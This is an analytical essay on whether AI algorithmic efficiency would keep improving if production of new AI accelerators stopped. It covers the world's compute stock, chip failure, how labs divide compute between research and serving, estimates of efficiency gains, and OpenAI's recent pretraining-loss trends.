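# Whether AI algorithms keep improving when the supply of new AI chips stops

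## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods and data that developers use to train AI systems. It lets them get the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Over the past decade, computing power has also grown enormously, because AI companies kept buying more and faster chips. The research organisation Epoch AI, which studied 231 language models in 2024, warned that the contributions of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate because the two grew together. It is therefore not settled how much algorithmic progress would continue if the supply of new AI chips stopped.

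### The scenario

Most AI computation runs on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Very few factories can make them. According to an essay from the think tank CIRSD a few years ago, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made all of the world's advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft.

In a chip freeze, production of new AI accelerators stops while those already in data centres keep running. Nobody can add to them or replace the ones that fail, but researchers can still look for ways to get more out of them. Suppose that a war or a blockade closes TSMC's plants in Taiwan and stops production for three to five years. A gap of that length is plausible because chip designers would have to win capacity at another manufacturer such as Samsung, rework their designs for its process, make new masks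 (the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon) and get through the early months of defective output. They would then have to wait for new factories, because Apple and every other TSMC customer would be competing for the same capacity.

A freeze on new chips caps how fast the world can compute, but the total amount of computation keeps growing. A company can put twice the computation into a training run by running it on the same chips for six months instead of three. There is a limit to this, because better methods would appear long before a run of several years finished.

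### Training and what it costs

Developers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, can do at most 1,979 trillion of these operations a second in a coarse 8-bit number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that figure to convert other chips into H100-equivalents, and estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A single H100 at top speed would take about 160 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so developers spread a run over many thousands of chips.

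In a training run, a program adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does its task well. Language models are trained in two stages. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, as training a predictor on a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The second stage, post-training, now relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training.

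Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it one in five has a loss of 1.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 10 and 5, and lower is better for both measures.

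Loss is a useful measure because its meaning has stayed the same while models have outgrown one benchmark after another, but it misses gains from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If a freeze stopped pretraining from improving, capability would therefore still rise, at least until developers had exhausted the gains from post-training on the same chips.

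Loss falls as a power of computation, a relation regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. In symbols, L = L₀ + k × C^(−α), where C is training compute (the computation in the final run), L₀ is the loss that would remain in any model because text is never fully predictable, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the computation would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above L₀, and another tenfold increase would remove 11 per cent of what was left. Improving a model through computation alone therefore requires multiplying the computation repeatedly, which a chip freeze prevents.

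### Efficiency as a substitute for chips

Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency, or A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed halves, A doubles. Their simplest measure uses the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. By 2026, developers could match that loss with 700 times less training compute, so A was 700 times larger. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better data. An opinion piece on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the gains may come from data improvements, such as filtering and text written by other models, rather than from cleverer algorithms.

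Effective compute is the computation a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a reference year. For example, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms. It should do about as well as a 10^26 FLOP run would have done in 2023.

For a single innovation the matching quantity is the compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculate it as a ratio:

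compute-equivalent gain = C_b / C_e

where C_b is the computation a baseline model took and C_e the computation a more efficient model took to perform equally well. Say that an old algorithm needs 100,000 accelerators for ninety days to produce a certain model, and that a new algorithm matches the result with a third of the computation. The gain is 3. The developer can now have the old model in thirty days. Or it can use the new algorithm on all 100,000 chips for the full ninety days, and train a model that would have taken 300,000 chips before. During a freeze that second option is worth 200,000 accelerators that no factory can deliver.

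Sanderson and colleagues work through a real example from the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, an efficiency gain of about 23 times. Such figures are rough because the models compared often differ in training data as well as algorithms, and developers seldom publish full details.

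An algorithmic gain can be expressed as a number of extra chips, but that number applies only to the kind of work and the size of training run on which researchers measured it. A method that reduces the compute needed for training does not by itself reduce the compute needed to answer customers, and some innovations help far more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper on the sources of efficiency gains, cites an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a freeze ended that growth, researchers would have to find a roughly fourfold gain every year, on top of the gains they already make, to keep effective compute rising at the same rate.

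### Old capabilities and new ones

A gain of 3 can be used to reach an existing capability with less computation or to reach a capability that no model had, and a freeze may affect these two uses very differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the two separately. For the first, it tracks how little computation models need to reach a given band of capability. For the second, it tracks how capability rises among models whose training compute lies within a factor of √2 of a reference level.

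If every innovation saved the same factor of computation in runs of every size, the two measurements would measure the same change. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how they can differ. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its "teacher", the language model BERT, for 3 per cent of the computation. By that count, the compute-equivalent gain is about 33, but the figure leaves out the computation that went into BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. If the largest run anyone has done took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with much less computation, but it cannot use another 10^25 FLOP to produce a better model.

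A similar doubt applies to comparisons that look more favourable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, with the same amount of training compute. That is a real gain in capability at fixed compute, but by then developers had spent years training far larger models, and could use lessons from those models or text the models had generated. In a freeze, frontier developers have no larger models to draw on. Cunningham and colleagues' theory allows algorithmic efficiency to accelerate while capability does not, for instance if capabilities reach a ceiling.

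If a chip freeze stopped only new capabilities from arriving, existing ones would keep getting cheaper, more companies and governments could train models that had them, and the same chips could run more copies of those models.

### What the chips are used for

A developer uses its accelerators for four kinds of work. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas, and training compute is for a model's final training run. The rest is inference compute, which runs finished models. Some of it serves customers, and some runs AI systems that work for the developer as researchers, writing code and launching experiments.

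In the theory of Cunningham and colleagues, experiments and AI researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce capability. A shortage of experiment compute slows the discovery of better methods, while a shortage of training compute limits how much capability those methods produce once they are found.

These categories overlap. Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to publish a breakdown of this sort. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they count the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning as internal inference, though these attempts are plainly part of training. Serving customers can also contribute to research when a company trains its next model on their conversations.

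Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides the best evidence of how an AI developer divides its compute between research and serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI counted the company's reported $4.1 billion of spending on model training as research compute, and estimated $2.7 billion for inference from its revenue and gross margin. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6%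 of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

These shares limit how much computation a company can gain for research during a freeze by taking chips away from customers. If customers use a third of the fleet, turning them all away raises the computation for research by half. A company can do that only once, and it loses the revenue that pays for the research.

### Two answers

One view is that the gains would continue, because testing ideas on small models takes little computing power and many of the good ideas help at every size. Sanderson and colleagues, who ask whether language models would keep improving if computing power froze at its current level, point to rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the order of words), FlashAttention (which cuts the time chips lose to moving data) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range). They conclude that limits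 on hardware might slow progress but could not prevent all of it. Better data may also need fewer new chips than bigger models do. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Supporters of this view can add that AI systems now do part of the research, and that there is no sign of researchers running out of better methods. As evidence on methods, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the electrical capacity of OpenAI's computing roughly tripled during 2025.

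The opposite view is that the gains would fade, because they come from growing scale and plentiful experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that computation, not the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. On this account, a few inventions became more valuable as training runs grew, which made it look as if new ones kept arriving. If training runs stopped growing, those gains would stop too. Experiments also need chips. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a team that can run only small tests will pursue some ideas that fail at scale and miss others that would work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. With that input fixed and ideas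 getting harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. The paper adopts this assumption partly to keep the model simple, and it also assumes that AI researchers could not make up for the missing chips.

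## How much computing power remains when new chips stop

Whether research could go on during a chip freeze depends partly on how many accelerators the world would still have. A freeze only stops the stock from growing, whereas a cut removes existing computing power by destroying data centres, stopping their electricity or ordering them to close. A war over Taiwan would be mostly a freeze for the AI companies, since most of their chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page (2026) shows that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

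### The stock and its growth

*Largest AI Data Center*, a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. In November Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, capacity would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may be slowing further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

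If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, destroying half the world's accelerators would return it to its level about nine months earlier. A freeze on new chips has no immediate effect, but capacity falls further below its old trend every month. After three years, it would be about one-eighteenth of what the trend implies.

That trend would probably not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If the stock would otherwise only have doubled each year, after three years it would have been eight times as large as the stock without new chips.

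Counting in H100-equivalents understates how much growth in serving capacity a freeze would prevent. The unit reflects only arithmetic speed, while serving a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI used an index that includes these factors and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips improved faster at serving than at arithmetic.

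The companies that build the most advanced models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for five of them at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the world total of 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent interval | Share of world total |
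|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing advertisements and, in Google's case, renting computing power to outside customers.

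OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI was therefore growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which it could still do after the supply of new chips stopped.

### Chips already made

The stock of running chips would keep growing for a while after production stopped, because many accelerators had been made but were not yet in use. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The range depends on whether a chip takes one quarter or two to go from sale to use. The remaining 4 to 8 million equaled a quarter to two-thirds of the running stock.

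Installation can be quick. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. Electricity can take much longer. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, about Nvidia servers that Amazon stored in warehouses because some of its sites lacked the power to run them. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth a month afterwards, and one of its teams complained that it had no clear forecast of when the chips would be installed. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. During a freeze, builders of power plants and data centres would have time to catch up, and these chips would come into use.

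Some of the reserve might never reach data centres. Nvidia may count a chip as sold once a server manufacturer receives it, well before it gets to a data centre. Several of the large server manufacturers are Taiwanese, and a blockade could trap any chips in their plants on the island.

### Factories outside Taiwan

Factories elsewhere could keep making processors. Manufacturers would still have to mount each processor beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging, and then build the resulting accelerator into a server. Taiwanese firms dominate this work, which was short of capacity even in peacetime. The finance chief of the chip designer Alchip said in Taipei Times' *Artificial intelligence companies warn of bottlenecks* (2026) that advanced packaging had created new capacity constraints across the industry.

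According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan. AMD's competing system, Helios, also depends on Taiwanese firms, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first chip.

TSMC's plant in Arizona is the most obvious alternative source. It began producing wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. President Trump has said he expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants can make a meaningful difference soon, because they are short of labour and water. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips and have their own packaging lines outside Taiwan, so they could supply complete accelerators once Nvidia and Google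 had redesigned their chips for them.

China would also keep producing chips. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, reports that Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 per cent of the total for all the sellers it counted. A year at that rate would add about 3 per cent to the stock that was running at the end of 2025. China is also preparing to depend less on Taiwan, and its regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign chip factories. A halt in Taiwan would therefore cut off nearly all of other countries' supply but leave China with most of its own small supply.

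New factories take years. Epoch AI has estimated the lead times, meaning the delay between deciding to build something and having it work:

- Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years. The Dutch company ASML supplies much of the equipment and needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and engineers then have to install it and reduce the share of defective chips.
- Building a new factory at the leading edge takes four to five years, including permits. Construction alone takes about three years for TSMC in Arizona.

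These estimates assume peacetime. After the loss of Taiwan, every chipmaker would order the same machines from ASML at once, and many of the engineers and suppliers who know how to run a chip factory would be unavailable. Governments might speed up the work in an emergency. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years, but a chip factory would be harder to speed up because it would have to wait for ASML's machines. Two years is therefore about the shortest plausible halt, and four or five years is plausible if the world has to build new factories.

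### Failure and ageing

Accelerators break down, and in a freeze nobody could order replacements. Meta's 2024 report on training the Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta traced 148 of these to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' main memory. If each of the 148 GPU faults had ruined a chip for good, Meta would have been losing about 6 per cent of the H100s a year, or 9 per cent counting the memory faults as well.

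Permanent losses were probably lower, because technicians can fix many faults by restarting or repairing a machine. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and parts fail more often as they wear out. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, so none has yet run for five years.

If 6 to 9 per cent of chips failed each year, between 69 and 78 per cent would still work after four years. If the reserve of uninstalled chips equalled a quarter of the running stock, it would replace failed chips for roughly three to four years, so the number of working accelerators might stay about level through most of a freeze.

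Companies also retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more for the same money. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. During a freeze, owners would have no better chips to buy, so they would keep old ones running for as long as they could. The stock is also young. At 2.6-fold annual growth, more than 60 per cent of the world's capacity is less than a year old.

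### How a laboratory divides its chips

A laboratory could gain computing power for experiments by taking chips from other work. The amount depends on how it divided its chips before, and the evidence on that division conflicts.

Epoch AI collected press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024, with the research cost spread over several years. Taken literally, these figures mean that research used a third as much computing as training, and at least one study of AI progress assumes that ratio. But "training" in a company's accounts can include much more than the final runs that produced its released models, such as small trial runs, failed runs and models that were never released.

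Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs, excluding preparatory trial runs, for the models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It concluded that most of OpenAI's research and development compute had gone to research and experiments. Its estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, based on their published accounts and the size of their training runs, show the same pattern. Research therefore probably uses more compute than training, contrary to the assumption that it uses a third as much.

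The total for 2024 is also uncertain. The reported training and research costs add up to $4 billion, but Epoch AI elsewhere puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion that year and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Part of the 2024 gap may come from how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

Companies split their compute between research and customers in different proportions. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic gave research about 60 per cent in 2025, according to spending figures that Epoch AI compiled, and over two-thirds in the first half of 2026.

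AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected a different division once AI systems did much of the research. In 2027, it projected, the leading company would devote 35 per cent of its compute to experiments, 20 per cent to generating training data and 5 to 10 per cent to running AI researchers. Anthropic was already within that last range in July 2026, when it used 12 per cent of its research compute, or roughly 8 per cent of all its compute, for AI-driven research.

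### Moving chips from customers to research

Suppose a laboratory moves half its serving chips to experiments. The number of months of growth this recovers is

months = 12 × ln(M) / ln(g)

where M is the factor by which experiment compute rises and g is the factor by which it was growing each year before the freeze. OpenAI's total capacity grew fourfold a year, so g = 4 if experiments kept a constant share.

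A laboratory with 100 units of computing power might use 50 for serving, 40 for experiments and 10 for final training. The even split between serving and research matches OpenAI's in 2025. The split between experiments and final training is illustrative, based on Epoch AI's finding that experiments took most of the research compute. Moving 25 units from serving to experiments raises experiments from 40 to 65, so M is about 1.6. That recovers about four months of growth.

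The table repeats the calculation for other divisions, and also for growth of 2.6-fold a year, the rate for the world's stock.

| Serving / experiments / final training | Experiments before and after | Months recovered at fourfold growth | Months recovered at 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 40 → 65 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 / 12.5 / 37.5 (research a third of training) | 12.5 → 37.5 | 10 | 14 |
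| 33 / 53 / 13 (serving a third, as at Anthropic) | 53 → 70 | 2 | 3 |

The disputed ratio of research to training changes the answer from four months to ten, but even the most favourable row recovers little more than a year. Anthropic would gain least because it already uses most of its chips for research.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, along with revenue of $16.3 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to the number of chips serving customers, halving those chips would leave $8.15 billion, too little to pay for the computing even before salaries.

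The loss would probably be smaller in practice. A laboratory would drop its least profitable customers first, and it could charge the others more because computing power would be scarce everywhere. More efficient software would let it keep more customers on fewer chips.

OpenAI is more exposed to a freeze. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts its revenue at a rate of over $40 billion a year in August, while it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. During a freeze its income would shrink, and it would need investors to keep paying for research. OpenAI also cannot reassign to research the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own cloud customers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that those chips provide perhaps a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI itself uses.

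A laboratory could instead get chips from other companies. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. During a freeze, prices would depend heavily on a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google and Meta have their own laboratories to supply.

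If OpenAI had acquired half the world's running accelerators at the end of 2025, its capacity would have risen 4.6-fold, equal to a little over a year of its usual growth. The five leading laboratories could not all have grown this much, because together they already used about 38 per cent of the stock. Taking every other accelerator in the world would have raised their combined capacity only 2.6-fold, equal to about eight months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

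## How fast efficiency has improved and where the gains came from

Moving and renting chips would recover little more than a year of growth, so any further gains during a freeze would have to come from better methods. Most researchers estimate that the training compute needed for a given result has fallen several-fold each year. Those estimates are rough, and some of the progress depended on a growing supply of chips.

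### Estimating the rate

To estimate the rate, researchers need to know how much computation each model's training took, how well the model performs and when it came out. They can then pick a level of performance and track the least computation that any model needed to reach it. Alternatively, they can fit an equation to all the models at once. A simple version is

S = a × ln C + b × t

where S is a model's performance, C its training compute and t its release date in years. The constant a measures how much performance rises with computation, and b how much it rises each year when computation stays the same. A year of better methods is then worth as much as multiplying the computation by e^(b/a). If b/a is 1.1, efficiency triples every year. If a were really twice as large, the gain would be only 1.7-fold.

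Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in 2024. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by perplexity on fixed texts. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year, and they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

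Their equation assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. In 2025 Parker Whitfill objected that some laboratories have better methods than others, and if those laboratories also train the largest models, the equation cannot separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. At that rate, the 22,000-fold gain shrinks to about threefold over the entire period.

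Ho's newsletter article also brings together later estimates, including one by Aaron Scher and one by Whitfill with two co-authors, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Training covered | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
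| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho's own best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since Scher and Ho give 80 per cent intervals and the others give 95 per cent intervals. The ranges are wide mainly because developers seldom publish their training compute and because models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, which leaves few data points for each trend line. Some of the results are absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which works out to a gain of nearly 250 million-fold over a year.

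Other errors bias the estimates in known directions. Developers can train models specifically for popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. Leaving out the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher also overstates the gain. On the other hand, nearly all the estimates miss most of the progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about the computation it takes.

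Ho still thinks efficiency probably improves several-fold a year, since quite different approaches all produce fast rates. But he admits that his best guess is hard to reconcile with the models themselves. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Part of the gap may come from growth in the size of training runs being counted as progress in methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this error to be small in AI companies' internal figures, because he thinks the companies measure their progress every few months.

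### Five kinds of gain

The gains fall into five kinds: architecture, training recipe, data, post-training and serving. A chip freeze would affect each of them differently.

The biggest change in architecture, the design of the network, came in 2017 and 2018, when the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that later improvements to the core learning method total less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He credits "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the network for each token, with a factor of two or three, and five smaller changes with a combined factor of less than 1.5. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he raised his estimate from a range of three to five to less than ten after readers objected that he had left out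 many recent techniques. One reader thought that Muon, a newer rule for adjusting a model's parameters, was worth a factor of two by itself.

A laboratory can use a better architecture on the chips it already has. Some architectural work would matter more in a freeze, because it gets around hardware limits. Early transformers needed so much memory for long texts that chips sat mostly idle, and newer forms of attention (the step in which the network relates each token to earlier ones) removed much of that need. But a freeze would hold back gains that depend on larger training runs, including much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

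The training recipe is how developers run the training. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been building models with too many parameters and training them on too little text. Correcting this balance, now known as Chinchilla scaling, took no extra chips, but researchers needed extra chips to find the mistake because they had to compare many very large runs. Byrnes suggests that this need for chips is one reason the correction took years.

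Engineers also work to keep chips busy. In large training runs, chips typically do between 40 and 55 per cent of the arithmetic that their specifications allow, and one of Byrnes's readers found that this share had changed by less than a factor of two since 2019. From that starting point, a laboratory could raise output by at most 1.8 to 2.5 times by using its chips perfectly. Storing numbers with fewer digits can also save computation, but each generation of chips supports only certain formats, so in a freeze developers would be limited to the formats their existing chips support.

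Historical rates may overstate what this engineering would deliver in a freeze. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was improving efficiency about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 per cent of capacity, buys more, and falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 per cent, the company may count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although it has only returned to its earlier level of use. Without new chips, the company would not have this loss to recover.

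Data improvements include better filtering, text and exercises written by human experts, and text written by other models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion in a recent year. Filtering and expert work need few chips. Text written by models needs more because a strong model has to generate it, but existing accelerators can do this.

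Post-training has produced large gains. A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues found that most individual techniques improved performance as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute would. Ho and a co-author put the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from using more computation on each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capabilities to the months when developers adopted reasoning, but notes that they were also using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at the time. One of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. A freeze would therefore limit post-training more than data work, because laboratories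 would have to divide a fixed stock of chips between training models to reason and running them.

Serving gains reduce the computation needed to answer users. Byrnes accepts an estimate that this computation falls about threefold a year for answers of the same quality, and thinks distillation explains most of the drop. For example, a small model distilled from Claude Opus 4.5 should be better than one of the same size distilled from Opus 3.5, so a developer can match the older small model with a smaller network. These savings need no new chips and would free existing ones for research. But they would slow down if the largest models stopped improving, because developers would have no better models to distil from.

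### Data against model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from two of these sources, training recipes and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open training recipe that represented the publicly known methods of the time, including the network design, and a public collection of text from the same year. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair comparison because the models had learned from different texts, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and repeated runs to reduce noise.

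At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were almost independent, so a new recipe helped even without new text. Together, they reduced the computation needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

A comparison of training costs gives nearly the same rate. According to Andrej Karpathy, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, while his own small model, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes attributes about 6-fold of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. That leaves 100-fold for better methods and data, or 1.9-fold a year over seven years. He guesses that data contributed a factor of eight, learning algorithms five, and engineering 2.5. Both rates are for small models, and both are far below the tenfold a year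 that Ho considers most likely for the whole field.

The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at top speed could do in about three hours in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training. A run of 10^25 FLOP is a million times larger. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less at that scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text while a large one can absorb almost anything. Frontier developers also train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Heavy filtering would shrink their supply of text so much that they would have to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, messier collection once.

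Recipe improvements, by contrast, probably matter more than the experiment suggests. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design made large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits as it spread over more chips. Their measure of saved computation doesn't count this benefit. In a freeze, however, such work would be less necessary because clusters would grow much less.

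Data is also limited, because the internet is not growing fast enough to keep supplying new text and developers can filter the existing text only so far. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can fill the gap. They have no particular reason to think it cannot, but if it fails, the main source of gains in their experiment would run out with or without new chips.

### OpenAI's falling losses

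The best recent evidence on large models comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, as a first step towards common limits on how far companies push their models. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent. At the later pace, OpenAI made as much progress in six months as it had previously made in three and a half years. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

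The acceleration is even sharper when measured in effective compute. Under the scaling law for loss, each equal reduction requires multiplying effective compute by a larger factor than the one before. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the yearly growth factor of effective compute would therefore have to exceed its old value raised to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow more than 130-fold a year. That is hard to believe, which suggests that something other than steady growth in scale or efficiency contributed to the acceleration.

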